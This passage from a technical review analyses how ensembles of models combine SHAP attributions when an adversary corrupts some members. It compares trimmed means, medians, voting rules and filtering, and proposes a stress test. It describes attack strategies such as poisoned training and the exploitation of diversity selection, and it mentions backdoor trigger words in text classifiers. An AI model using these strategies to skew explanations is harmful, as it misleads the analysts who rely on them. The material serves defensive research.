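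### Bounds that hold with high probability

The bounds above compare the consensus with the average of the honest members actually trained. Other results concern the consensus's distance from the long-run mean μ, so they must also allow for random error. They assume that the values are drawn independently from one distribution and that an adversary then corrupts a share ε of them.

Lugosi and Mendelson analyse a variant of the trimmed mean. It splits the sample in half, uses one half to set an upper and a lower cut-off, replaces any value in the other half that lies beyond a cut-off with the cut-off itself, and averages that half. For any distribution with a finite variance σ², and with probability at least 1 − δ, the error satisfies

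$$|\hat\mu-\mu|\le c\,\sigma\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}\right),$$

where N is the size of each half and c is a fixed constant. The second term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as N grows. The first term is the price of contamination. It depends only on the share ε, so adding members does not reduce it.

The square root in the first term is unavoidable if finite variance is the only assumption. When the adversary hid the five high values of an interchangeable feature, 20% contamination shifted the mean by 0.5 standard deviations, close to √0.2 = 0.45. If the distribution's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, Lugosi and Mendelson can replace √ε with ε√log(1/ε). At 4% contamination, this reduces the term from 0.20 to 0.07 before multiplying by the constant.

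Oliveira and colleagues prove a similar bound for the ordinary trimmed mean, and they do not need a finite variance. At a confidence level of 1 − δ, the analyst trims the number of corrupted values plus log(4/δ), rounded up, from each end. For 95% confidence, that means five more values per end than the adversary controls. The extra trimming guards against extreme values that arise naturally. The error is then at most

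$$C\left(\inf_{p\ge1}\nu_p\,\varepsilon^{1-1/p}+\inf_{1\le q\le2}\nu_q\left(\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{M}\right)^{1-1/q}\right),$$

where νₚ measures the spread of the distribution by averaging the pth power of the distance from the mean and then taking the pth root. A larger p gives more weight to extreme values. The symbol "inf" means that the bound holds for whichever p and q make each term smallest.

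Setting p and q to 2 gives the same two terms as Lugosi and Mendelson's bound, σ√ε and a sampling error proportional to 1/√M. If the tails are light enough for ν₄ to be finite, the contamination term can instead be ν₄ε^(3/4). For normal values and 4% contamination, this lowers the term from 0.20σ to 0.12σ, again before multiplying by the constant. The same trimmed mean satisfies the bound for every p, so the analyst doesn't need to know which p is best but does need to know ε.

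De Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, study the median-of-means, which divides the members at random into blocks of equal size, averages each block and takes the median of the block averages. Averaging within blocks reduces random error, and the median protects against corrupted blocks. In the worst case, every corrupted member corrupts a different block, so there must be more than twice as many blocks as corrupted members. With five corrupted members out of 25, the rule needs at least 11 blocks, each with at most two members. With twelve corrupted, it needs 25 blocks of one, which makes it the plain median.

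For distributions with a finite variance and a contamination share of up to 40%, their bound has the same form as Lugosi and Mendelson's:

$$|\hat\mu-\mu|\le C\,\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{M}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\right).$$

If we ignore constants, the contamination term becomes the larger one when M exceeds log(2/δ)/ε. For 95% confidence, this happens at about 18 members when 20% are corrupted and at about 92 when 4% are. An ensemble of 25 with five corrupted members is past this point, so training more members brings little benefit.

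De Juan and Mazuelas also cover the plain median. If the distribution is symmetric and has enough of its values near the centre, as normal and Student's t-distributions do, the median's contamination term falls from √ε to ε. This is the best possible order for normal data, and the trimmed mean does not reach it. The result agrees with the smaller bias calculated for the median above.

None of these theorems applies directly to an ensemble of 25 models at 95% confidence. The table gives the approximate size of the smallest ensemble for which each theorem's conditions can hold.

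| Result | Rule | Contamination term | Members needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugosi and Mendelson | Split-sample variant of the trimmed mean | σ√ε | Over 200, even with no corruption |
| Oliveira and colleagues | Trimmed mean | νₚε^(1−1/p) | 28 with no corruption, about 65 at 20% |
| De Juan and Mazuelas | Median of means | σ√ε | 369 |
| De Juan and Mazuelas | Median, symmetric data | σε | Over 130, with less than 17% corrupted |

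Lugosi and Mendelson's estimator sets its cut-offs at a fraction 8ε + 12 log(4/δ)/N from each end of the sample. At a contamination share ε of 20%, the first term alone is 1.6, which is more than the whole sample, so the estimator cannot be computed for an ensemble of any size. The paper's explicit error bound also has large constants. With 4% of the values corrupted, the bound is at least 5.7 standard deviations, or 0.28 in the running example, for any number of members. The theorems were designed to show how error depends on contamination and sample size, and they do not give usable margins of error for a small ensemble.

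These bounds also apply only when the members are independent draws. Members trained with independent random seeds on a fixed dataset meet this condition, provided that μ is the mean attribution for that dataset. The members of a full DASH ensemble do not, because the selection step chooses each model for its difference from those already chosen. For such an ensemble, only the bounds that hold for every sample are valid.

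## The contamination experiment and why its flip rate falls

The results so far on corrupted models are calculations and theorems. The only direct experiment appears to be a small contamination sweep in an appendix to *The Attribution Impossibility* by Caraker and colleagues. They replaced up to 20 of 25 models with adversarial ones and measured the average flip rate of the consensus under two combining rules.

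| Corrupted members, k | Contamination share | Flip rate, mean | Flip rate, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| 12 | 48% | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| 20 | 80% | 0.047 | 0.044 |

The flip rate falls at every step in the table, although Caraker and colleagues introduce the table by saying that the rate "degrades" under contamination. They acknowledge the fall just below the table and call it counterintuitive.

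They also conclude that the sweep confirms the mean as the best rule for uncorrupted ensembles, but the two rules tie in the first row, the only one without corruption. In the last two rows the trimmed mean has the lower flip rate, which they describe as a marginal improvement. A lower flip rate is not necessarily an improvement, though, since corrupting 20 members cuts the mean's flip rate by more than a third.

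### What the appendix leaves out

Caraker and colleagues do not say how they made the adversarial models. They could have altered the training data, searched for unusual seeds or overwritten the attributions. They also omit the dataset, the feature pairs they averaged over, the number of repeated ensembles and any error bars. The paper uses "flip rate" in several senses, and they don't specify which one applies here. It most likely means disagreement between repeated ensembles, because their explanation of the fall makes sense only with that meaning.

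The trimming fraction is missing too, which makes the second row hard to interpret. Five corrupted members are too many for a 5% trimmed mean of 25 members to remove, but a 20% trimmed mean could remove all five. The sweep also leaves out the median, which Caraker and colleagues recommend for adversarial settings.

The appendix names a script, dash_breakdown_point.py, that should reproduce the sweep. The README in Caraker and colleagues' public repository gives a total of 51 experiment scripts and lists a dozen by name, but not this one.

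Another table in the paper gives a rough idea of how large the random error might be. When Caraker and colleagues compared averaging with other methods on synthetic data, uncorrupted ensembles of 25 models had flip rates between 3.1% and 3.8%, with 95% confidence intervals about two percentage points wide. The sweep starts at 7.5%, above all those intervals, so it must have used different data, different pairs or a different measure. If its random error is similar, the 0.3-point difference between the two rules at k = 20 could easily be noise. The fall from 7.5% to 4.7% is more likely to be real, but this can't be confirmed without error bars.

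### The first-mover explanation

Caraker and colleagues attribute the fall in flip rate to adversarial models breaking the first-mover symmetry. Two independent consensuses normally disagree half the time about an interchangeable pair such as salary and bonus. Corrupted models that all favour salary shift every ensemble's consensus towards it, so the consensuses agree more often.

To see how strong this effect can be, suppose every member favours either salary or bonus, always by the same amount. Each honest member is equally likely to favour either one, and each corrupted member favours salary. Under the mean, bonus ranks above salary only if at least 13 of the 25 members favour it.

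| Corrupted members, k | Chance that bonus ranks first | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 13% | 23% |
| 12 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% |

The correct result for this pair is a tie, but the corrupted members create a false order. The flip rate falls because every ensemble now contains that same order.

The explanation is plausible, but the measured effect is too small for a strong version of it. Five corrupted members cut the flip rate by more than half in the calculation, but only from 7.5% to 7.4% in the sweep. Either the adversarial models had much less influence than in the calculation, or most of the flips came from pairs that they hardly affected.

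The fall in the flip rate suggests that the adversarial models favoured the same features from one ensemble to the next. Independent noise would have raised the flip rate for a pair of features with a small true difference. For example, if the true gap is 0.1 standard deviations and the attributions from 20 of the 25 ensemble members are pure noise of the usual size, the flip rate rises from 43% to almost 50%.

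Caraker and colleagues' experiments also show that undirected damage to data tends to increase disagreement. They trained 30 models on synthetic data with 20 pairs of correlated features, and 12 of the pairs were unstable. After they deleted 10% of the values at random, all 20 were unstable. These disagreements are between single models rather than ensembles.

The flip rate could fall even if the adversarial models' attributions were arbitrary and not aimed at a particular feature order. If the same 20 adversarial models appeared in every repeated ensemble, whatever order they produced together would recur each time, and only the five uncorrupted models would vary.

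### How a captured ranking can look stable

For interchangeable features neither order is correct, so the harm is a false distinction. Corruption can also reverse a real difference while making the consensus more stable. Suppose that salary truly matters more than bonus. In each honest member, the gap between their attributions is normally distributed with mean Δ and standard deviation σ. Each of the k corrupted members reports a gap of exactly a in favour of bonus. Under the mean, the consensus puts salary first with probability

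$$\Pr(\text{correct order})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{(M-k)\,\Delta-k\,a}{\sigma\sqrt{M-k}}\right).$$

For example, in an ensemble of 25 models with a small true gap of Δ = 0.1σ and a false gap of a = 0.2σ, the fraction is 0.5 when no models are corrupted. The order is then correct 69% of the time, and the flip rate is 2 × 0.69 × 0.31, or 43%. With 20 corrupted models, the numerator is 0.5σ − 4σ = −3.5σ and the denominator is 2.24σ. The fraction is −1.57, which gives a 6% chance of the correct order and a flip rate of 11%.

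The next table applies the same calculation to each contamination level in the sweep. The values are for one invented pair and do not reconstruct the experiment.

| Corrupted members, k | Chance of correct order | Flip rate | Average shift from clean consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 43% | 0 |
| 5 | 59% | 48% | 0.06σ |
| 12 | 38% | 47% | 0.14σ |
| 20 | 6% | 11% | 0.24σ |

As the number of corrupted members, k, increases, the average gap shifts in proportion to k and the chance of a correct order falls. The flip rate first rises, because the corrupted members bring the average gap closer to zero, where chance decides the order. It falls once they have pushed the average well past zero. The corrupted members also report identical values, so they add no random variation. With 20 of them, the standard deviation of the consensus gap is 0.09σ instead of 0.20σ.

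If the gap in the 20 corrupted members is instead 0.15σ in favour of salary, the flip rate is again 11%, but the order is correct 94% of the time. The flip rate alone cannot distinguish these two cases, because 2p(1 − p) is the same for p and 1 − p. If every pair in the sweep behaved alike, the measured 4.7% would mean that about 97.6% of ensembles put the pair in the same order. That order could be right or wrong, and an average over many pairs could include both correctly and incorrectly ordered pairs.

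Trimming can make a captured ranking look even more stable. We can keep the 20 corrupted members at 0.2σ in favour of bonus but discard the five highest and five lowest gaps before averaging. Only five members are honest, so this removes every honest gap that differs from the false one. The 15 remaining gaps are all 0.2σ in favour of bonus, so the flip rate is exactly zero and the order is always wrong.

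The trimmed mean's slightly lower flip rate in the sweep could therefore mean either that trimming resisted the adversary or that the adversary controlled the trimmed mean more completely than the plain mean. The second explanation is more likely at 80% contamination, because most of the values are corrupted and no averaging rule can identify the uncorrupted minority. The flip rate cannot show whether trimming protected the correct ranking at any contamination level.

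### Stability measures without an adversary

Models can disagree seriously despite a high stability score, even when nobody has tampered with them. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, the repeated random forests had a stability of 0.978 at ρ = 0.9 but a top-five agreement of only 0.375.

These two figures for the forests are compatible because the Spearman correlation covers all 50 features. Suppose two rankings agree on the lowest 37 features but put the top 13 in independent random orders. Their top fives then share 25/13, or about 1.9, features on average, an agreement of 38%, but their expected Spearman correlation is still 0.983.

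Caraker and colleagues interpret the forests' results as a sign of stable but systematically different attributions, and warn that a stable consensus may converge to an incorrect ranking. The warning is sound, but top-five agreement isn't evidence for it because, like stability, it compares repeated runs with each other and not with the true importances. The low agreement shows that the forests' top features differed between runs. The forests' higher prediction error, 0.957 against 0.591 for DASH, is a reason to distrust their attributions but does not show which features they misranked.

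The Breast Cancer data offer a somewhat better comparison. Random forests and DASH were almost equally stable, at 0.922 and 0.925, but in a test of how attributions respond when features are removed, the forests scored only 0.005 and DASH scored 0.143. Caraker and colleagues conclude that the forests are stable because they spread credit widely, rather than because they are accurately sensitive to individual features. The low score is ambiguous in these data, though, because a forest that loses one measure of tumour size can use another.

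*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* examines SHAP estimators that fill in absent features from a background sample of the training data. Choosing this background with K-Means, which condenses the data into weighted clusters, instead of at random made repeated explanations of the same model much more consistent. The study then compared these explanations with reference explanations computed from the full training data.

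On Give Me Some Credit, a large credit dataset, the K-Means explanations often had different top-three features from the reference. The difference exceeded a benchmark based on randomly perturbed rankings in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the type of model. For a decision tree, the figure was 89% with K-Means and 6% with random samples, so K-Means was further from the reference even though its results were more consistent from run to run. Not all of this difference is error, because a condensed background changes the quantity that SHAP estimates.

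The choice of metric also changed how stable the explanations seemed. For the same dataset, the study computed five explanations of each case and compared them in pairs. When the metric was the distance between attribution values, the share of comparisons that exceeded a random benchmark rounded to 0% for every model. When it was based on the top three features, the share ranged from 10% to 65% with the sampling methods other than K-Means. With random background samples, one neural network's leading feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons.

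The two benchmarks are not equally strict, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The benchmark for attribution values randomly divides a fixed total of 0.4 among the features, regardless of how large the attributions are in a given case. The change in the leading feature does not require a benchmark.

### A better test

A new experiment should first measure how far corruption moves the consensus. Each run would train 25 honest models and combine their attributions into a clean consensus, then corrupt k of those models, combine the attributions again and record the distance between the two results for each feature. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation of the honest models' values for that feature would make features comparable. Because both results come from the same 25 models, ordinary variation between ensembles largely cancels.

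The second measure should be the top-feature error rate, which is how often the corrupted consensus has a different top feature from the clean one. The clean consensus can also be wrong, so the test needs a reference consensus from several hundred separate honest models. On synthetic data, where the experimenter can set the true effects, it would be useful to include pairs of features that are clearly different, slightly different and exactly interchangeable. A reversed order counts as an error for the first two kinds of pair, while any confident order counts as an error for interchangeable features.

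Reports should also include the number of ties, because a rule that declares nearly every pair tied would have a very low flip rate but little practical use. In Caraker and colleagues' comparison of methods, CI SHAP ranked two features only if their confidence intervals did not overlap. Its flip rate at ρ = 0.5 was 0.2%, compared with 3.8% for averaging 25 models, but it ranked only about 22 of the 40 pairs.

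One adversary is not enough, since each combining rule has different weaknesses. The table lists five that would cover the main possibilities.

| Adversary | What the corrupted members report | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random faults | Their own attributions, shuffled among the features | Tests resistance to undirected errors |
| Gross outliers | A huge value for one feature | Tests the breakdown point |
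| Moderate values | A value one standard deviation above the honest mean | Tests whether plausible false values survive trimming |
| Informed adversary | Values chosen after seeing every honest attribution | Tests the worst case |
| Poisoned training | SHAP values of models trained on altered data | Tests what an attacker can achieve in practice |

The informed adversary should also choose which members to replace. Oliveira and colleagues note that this kind of contamination is hard for an estimator to handle, so a rule that performs well against it should also cope with other kinds of contamination. An attacker who poisons training is likely to be weaker, because they must produce a working model and so cannot choose its attributions freely. Testing this attacker would show how pessimistic the worst-case calculations are.

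The contamination levels should fall on both sides of each rule's limit. With 25 members, testing k = 0, 1, 2, 5, 6, 12, 13 and 20 would cover both sides for the median and for trimmed means with g = 1 and g = 5. The original sweep jumped from 5 to 12 to 20, so it could not have shown where a trimmed mean with g = 5 starts to fail.

Every run should use newly trained models, because drawing repeatedly from a small pool makes results look more stable than they are, as it did in the measured flip rate of 0% for ensembles of 50. Fifty runs of 25 honest models would take 1,250 fits, fewer than the 2,160 that Caraker and colleagues used in one of their searches for unstable settings. The same honest models could be reused for every adversary except poisoned training, which needs extra models.

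Fifty runs would be enough to detect large effects on the ranking. The standard error of an error rate would be at most seven percentage points, so a fall in correct orders from 69% to 6% would be easy to see. Small differences in flip rate are much harder to establish. Distinguishing 4.7% from 4.4% at the 5% significance level would take about 37,000 independent comparisons for each rule if the two rules had separate ensembles, and fewer if both were tested on the same ones.

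Confidence intervals should be computed by resampling whole runs. Fifty runs give 1,225 pairs, but these are not independent observations, because each run appears in 49 of them. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* makes the same point about the ten pairs it forms from five explanations. The resampling should also exclude pairs that compare a run with a copy of itself, since these agree perfectly.

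According to the earlier calculations, a trimmed mean with g = 5 should jump at the sixth gross outlier but shift only gradually under moderate values. If it moved far from the clean consensus with only two or three gross outliers, the most likely cause would be an implementation error, because the limit at k = 5 holds for any set of honest values. A large shift under moderate values would instead suggest that the honest attributions are far from normally distributed, for example because they form two clusters.

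## Choosing members, combining rankings and treating attributions as vectors

A trimmed mean or a median is applied after the members are chosen, so the choice of members can also help defend against corrupted models.

### Selecting members before combining them

DASH's accuracy filter removes broken models, such as one trained on scrambled data, but not accurate models with misleading attributions. An adversary who overwrites a model's attributions after training does not change the model's predictions or its score.

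An analyst could detect overwritten SHAP values by recomputing them from each member's stored model, because TreeSHAP always gives the same values for the same model and reference data. This would not detect a model that the adversary had trained to rely on the wrong features. The DASH software also accepts attributions and validation scores from other programs, and an analyst who receives only these numbers cannot recompute the attributions.

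The filter can raise the share of corrupted models. If an adversary controls 10 of the 200 models that DASH trains, the corrupted share is 5%. It rises to 22% if all ten predict well enough to be among the 46 or so models that typically pass the filter.

The next step, diversity selection, can raise it further. Caraker and colleagues list how much each feature improves a model's splits, and define the distance between two models as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists. This distance is 0 if the models use the features in the same proportions and 1 if they share no features. The method repeatedly adds the candidate whose distance to the nearest chosen model is largest, and stops early once every remaining candidate is within 0.05 of a chosen model.

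This rule favours outliers. Suppose the ten corrupted models come in four kinds. Each kind gives half its importance to the applicant's age, which the adversary wants to promote, and half to a second feature that differs between kinds, so any two kinds are 0.5 apart. Suppose honest models are within 0.3 of one another and more than 0.5 from any corrupted model. After the first honest model, the next four choices are all corrupted, one of each kind. If the procedure then adds seven more honest models and stops, the ensemble has the usual 12 members.

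| Stage | Models | Corrupted | Contamination share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Passed the accuracy filter | 46 | 10 | 22% |
| Chosen for diversity | 12 | 4 | 33% |

This case is an inference from the algorithm, and no published experiment appears to have tested it. Caraker and colleagues left adversarial stress tests for a later version of their paper.

Identical copies of one corrupted model would get only one place, so the adversary needs models that agree about the target feature and differ elsewhere. Overwriting SHAP values alone would not make a model look unusual, because the selection step compares split improvements. The adversary would have to alter the split improvements too, or change what the models learn, and the models must still predict well. Changing what they learn without losing much accuracy is easiest when the target feature is collinear with an important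 one, since a model can then use one in place of the other.

But if all ten corrupted models differed enough from one another, the rule would choose all ten before choosing a second honest one. With the same eight honest models, the corrupted ones would be a majority, 10 of 18.

Even four corrupted members out of 12 weaken the later defences. Trimming two values from each end still leaves two corrupted values among the remaining eight. If the honest attributions are normally distributed and the corruption is one-sided, the median's large-sample bias rises from 0.07 standard deviations of the honest attributions when 5% of members are corrupted to 0.67 when 33% are.

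Choosing at random from the models that pass the filter would remove the preference for outliers. In the synthetic tests, random selection was almost as stable as diversity selection (0.976 versus 0.977) and spread credit slightly less evenly within correlated groups (a coefficient of variation of 0.187 versus 0.176). But it cannot undo the effect of the filter. Twelve models chosen at random from the 46 would include 2.6 corrupted ones on average, and four or more about 23% of the time.

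Caraker and colleagues also offer the simpler option of removing one of any two models whose importance rankings have a correlation above 0.95. This has a milder form of the same weakness, because it removes some of the uncorrupted models that resemble one another and keeps unusual models.

### Combining rankings instead of values

Converting each member's attributions to ranks limits any single member's influence on the combined result. In the invented example below, four uncorrupted members have identical attributions and a fifth member is corrupted.

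| | Income | Debt ratio | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each honest member | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Corrupted member | 0 | 4 | 100 |
| Mean attribution | 4.8 | 4.0 | 20.8 |
| Average rank | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The mean attribution puts age first, but the average rank keeps the order given by the uncorrupted models. Raising the false value from 100 to a million would not change any rank.

Ordering features by average rank is called the Borda count. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) adapts several voting rules, including the Borda count and the Copeland method, to networks without a central server. The Copeland method compares features in pairs and scores each by its majority wins minus its losses. The Kemeny consensus is the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements in total with the members' rankings. In the example, the honest order disagrees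 only with the corrupted member, on all three pairs, for a total of 3. The reverse order has a total of 12.

A feature that wins every head-to-head majority vote always comes first in the Kemeny consensus. However, finding that consensus is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large problem.

The Borda count is easy to compute but less robust than the example suggests. One member can move a feature's average rank by up to (P − 1)/M places, where P is the number of features. With 50 features and 25 members, that is almost two places. Suppose all 24 honest members rank income first and the debt ratio second, and the corrupted member ranks the debt ratio first and income last. The average ranks are

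$$\text{income: }\frac{24\times1+50}{25}=2.96,\qquad \text{debt ratio: }\frac{24\times2+1}{25}=1.96.$$

A single corrupted member has reversed an order on which the other 24 agree. Reversing the order under the plain mean took three corrupted members in the earlier example with average shares of 0.30 and 0.20. Under the Copeland and Kemeny rules, income still beats the debt ratio by 24 votes to 1, and the adversary would need to corrupt 13 of the 25 members to reverse an order on which all the honest members agree.

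Le Caillec and colleagues report that both Borda and Copeland were robust to contaminated rankings in their experiments, but the calculation above shows that Borda's robustness depends on the corrupted members' rankings. One remedy is to discard the rankings furthest from the rest before averaging the ranks. *Statistical Depth Functions for Ranking Distributions* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, any corruption that breaks this trimmed version also breaks the ordinary Borda count. In the 50-feature example, trimming would discard the corrupted ranking and restore the order given by the uncorrupted models. DASH's diversity step, by contrast, selects the least typical models.

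Majority rules are vulnerable when the honest members disagree. *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) measures how much of a distribution of rankings an adversary must change to move the consensus by a given distance. In one example with four items, changing less than 5% of the distribution was enough to flip at least half of the pairs in the Kemeny consensus. Moving the consensus took a large attack when almost all the rankings were identical, but a small attack could swap two adjacent items when the rankings were split between two that differed only in the order of those items.

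Interchangeable features produce such a split, so one corrupted vote can decide their order, just as one corrupted value can move their medians. Ranks also discard the size of the gap between features, so a member that divides the importance 51 to 49 has the same influence on the pair's order as one that divides it 67 to 33.

Goibert and colleagues recommend allowing ties. Their procedure starts from a consensus ranking and merges similar items into groups of equal rank. In their experiments, this was more robust than the Kemeny consensus without losing precision. Caraker and colleagues reach the same remedy from their impossibility theorem, noting that accepting ties restores consistency. They compare the theorem with Arrow's theorem, which shows a conflict between several desirable properties in voting.

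In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) applied voting rules directly to attributions. They computed ten kinds of attribution for each image classifier, ranked image patches by importance, and combined the rankings. One test masked the highest-ranked patches and then scored the classifier, so a lower score meant that the ranking had found more important patches. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best single method scored 0.34. The Borda and Kemeny rules scored 0.35, and two other voting rules scored 0.37 and 0.39.

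The voting rules improved to between 0.30 and 0.32 when Xu and colleagues combined only explanations that fitted a noise model. In that model, a ranking becomes exponentially less likely the further it is from the true one. The best single method still did better on another measure, which counts how often masking changes the prediction. The study did not include corrupted votes. Coordinated false rankings would violate the noise model, but a test of fit might not reveal this, because it has to use the combined ranking in place of the unknown true one.

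### Why errors in separate features add up

A member's attributions for P features form a vector, and the distance between two such vectors combines the differences in all the features. If corruption shifts the median of every feature by 0.32 standard deviations, as a 20% share can, the consensus for 50 features is wrong by a total distance of

$$\sqrt{50\times0.32^2}\approx2.3$$

standard deviations. In general, the total grows in proportion to √P. This matters most to someone who uses the whole explanation. An error in the order of two features depends only on those two, however many others there are.

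The geometric median treats each member as one point. It is the vector with the smallest total distance to all the members' vectors:

$$\hat x=\arg\min_y\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lVert y-x_i\rVert.$$

If we draw an arrow of length 1 from the geometric median towards each member, the arrows sum to zero, unless the median coincides with a member. A corrupted member contributes only one arrow of length 1, however far away it is. According to *Distributed Robust Learning* (2014), the breakdown point is therefore one half, the same as for the ordinary median.

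The geometric median also avoids the additivity problem caused by trimming each feature separately. It is a weighted average of the members that uses the same weights for every feature, so its SHAP values add up to the average of the members' totals under those weights. In the earlier example with salary, bonus and overtime pay, the separate medians accounted for only 3 of the 9 points of risk. The geometric median gives each feature 3 points, which accounts for all 9.

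Its protection against a large distance error is only slightly better, however. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) cites a proof that an adversary can still move the geometric median by an amount of order ε√P, where ε is the contamination share. The next calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the honest attributions are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. Honest members are then about √P from their centre. If all the corrupted members lie in one direction, the geometric median moves a distance t in that direction until the arrows balance:

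$$(1-\varepsilon)\frac{t}{\sqrt{P+t^2}}\approx\varepsilon.$$

For ε = 0.2 and P = 50, t is about 1.8. The adversary can choose the direction of the shift, so all of it can fall on a single feature. The table compares the calculated shifts in a large ensemble.

| Rule, 20% corrupted, 50 features | Attack on one feature | Attack on all features |
|---|---|---|
| Median of each feature | 0.32 | 2.3 |
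| Geometric median | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The geometric median is easier to manipulate for an adversary who wants to promote one feature. The corrupted members could report the honest members' average for the other 49 features and a value only two standard deviations too high for the promoted one. The calculation overstates the problem if attributions for many features vary little or are correlated, because the honest members are closer to their centre in those cases.

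*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) proves a limit that holds for any honest values. With k corrupted members, fewer than half of M, the geometric median's distance from the honest average is at most

$$2\left(1+\frac{k}{M-2k}\right)$$

times the honest members' average distance from that average. The factor is 2.7 for five corrupted members of 25 and 26 for twelve. The honest members' average distance itself grows with the number of features, so this guarantee weakens as features are added.

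### Filtering and the number of members it needs

*Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* (2021) describes Tukey's median as an exception because its error bound does not depend on the number of features. However, the time needed to compute it grows exponentially with the number of features, so it is impractical for 50 features.

The multivariate trimmed mean of Lugosi and Mendelson has a similar advantage and the same drawback. It takes a trimmed mean along every possible direction, including mixtures of features, and returns a point consistent with all the results. For any distribution with finite variances, its error is at most

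$$\frac{c}{\sqrt N}\left(\sqrt{V}+\sqrt{\lambda\log(1/\delta)}\right)+c\sqrt{\lambda\varepsilon}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here V is the sum of the features' variances, λ is the largest variance in any direction, N is half the sample size and c is a fixed constant. The last term, the cost of corruption, depends only on the worst direction and not on the number of features. But the trimming level in the proof is at least 2,560 log(2/δ)/N. At 95% confidence, this stays below 1 only with about 19,000 members, even without corruption.

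Filtering is a faster way to get a similar guarantee. Corrupted members can move the average far in some direction only if they also increase the variance in that direction, so the procedure finds the direction in which the members vary most. If the variance there is larger than uncorrupted members could plausibly produce, it removes members that are extreme in that direction. It repeats these steps until no direction has more variance than is plausible, then averages the remaining members to get the consensus. Because filtering removes whole members, the consensus remains additive.

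*Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reduced the number of samples that filtering needs and tested the method. Its filter's error was almost indistinguishable from ordinary sampling noise, while the errors of rival methods grew with the dimension.

Filtering still needs many more members than a typical ensemble has. Lugosi and Mendelson cite a guarantee for an efficient estimator that requires a sample of order (P/ε) log P. The table gives this value for datasets from the DASH benchmark at a contamination share of ε = 20%. The figures omit the constant factor, so they show only the scale.

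| Dataset | Features | (P/ε) log P |
|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 8 | 83 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 510 |
| Synthetic | 50 | 978 |
| Superconductor | 81 | 1,780 |

When features outnumber members, honest members can look corrupted. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction. With 50 features and 25 honest members, the largest sample variance is typically about 5, because the random differences between so few members always line up along some direction. A filter can't tell this excess variance from an attack. With 1,000 members, the largest sample variance would be about 1.5, and extra variance from corrupted members would be easier to see.

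Interchangeable features can also cause a filter to discard honest members. If half the honest members have salary as the first-mover and half have bonus, the members vary most in the difference between salary and bonus, and the filter may treat this variation as suspicious. An analyst could avoid this by grouping such features before filtering, which also reduces P, but the consensus would then not rank the features within a group.

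*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) describes an extension for samples in which only a small share of the values are uncorrupted. The extension returns a list of candidate averages, at least one of which is close to the true average.

### Optimised weights

An analyst can weight some attributions more than others instead of discarding any. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) do this in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* for several explanation methods applied to one model. For each prediction, they choose non-negative weights that sum to 1 and minimise a measure of poor quality. One measure, average sensitivity, is how much the attributions change when the input changes slightly. Another, infidelity, is the mismatch between the attributions and the changes in the model's output when parts of the input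 are altered. Both lead to a quadratic optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

When the score is a squared error, the combined explanation's score equals the weighted average of the individual scores minus a term that measures how much the explanations differ. The combined explanation therefore never scores worse than that average, but it is guaranteed to be at least as good as the best individual method only if the weights are well chosen.

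Decker and colleagues computed the weights from 50 altered inputs per image and tested them on 200 new ones. The table gives results for 500 ImageNet images, and lower scores are better.

| Explanation | Average sensitivity, VGG16 network | Infidelity, ResNet18 network |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.515 | 2.916 |
| Plain mean of seven methods | 0.596 | 2.928 |
| Weights optimised for that measure | 0.424 | 2.595 |

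Optimising one property can worsen another. On VGG16, weights chosen for low infidelity gave a sensitivity of 0.644, worse than the plain mean's. The best weights also varied between images, often over almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

These experiments address disagreement between methods, not corrupted models. Decker and colleagues warn that a weakness shared by all the methods can carry over to the combination. A corrupted model creates such a weakness, because every method explains the same model.

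Weighting the members of an ensemble in the same way could even help an adversary. A corrupted member that gives identical attributions for every applicant has a sensitivity of zero, so an optimiser that minimised only sensitivity could give it all the weight. Infidelity is a better safeguard, since overwritten attributions would not match the member's predictions, but a model the adversary had trained to rely on the wrong features could still score well. Both points are inferences from the definitions, not experimental results.

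### Defences against altered inputs

Averaging the explanations from several methods, without optimised weights, gives some protection when an attacker can alter only the input. Rieger and Hansen changed 100 images so that each one's explanation would resemble that of a different image. The attack raised the correlation with the target explanation by 0.74 to 0.82 for individual methods and by 0.54 for the average of three. A second attack tried to remove all importance from the centre of the image. The average kept 14% of the original importance there, compared with 1% to 6% for individual methods. Both attacks still changed the average substantially.

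*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) offers a formal guarantee against altered inputs. Its ensemble runs one base model on many random subsets of an input's features, such as the words of a text, and takes a majority vote. A word's importance is proportional to how often the base model gives the winning label when the subset includes that word. The method reuses the vote's predictions, so it adds almost no computing time.

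If an attacker changes the ensemble's prediction by altering up to T words, the guarantee gives a minimum number of those words that must appear among the words reported as most important. An altered word can affect only the subsets that contain it. In the main text-classification experiments, each subset kept 20% of the words, so one altered word can affect about 20% of the votes and three can affect about 49%. To change the outcome, the attacker must change many of those votes, which raises the altered words' importance. In tests on film reviews containing hidden trigger words, the five words that EnsembleSHAP ranked highest included 89% of the triggers on average, compared with 49% for Shapley values.

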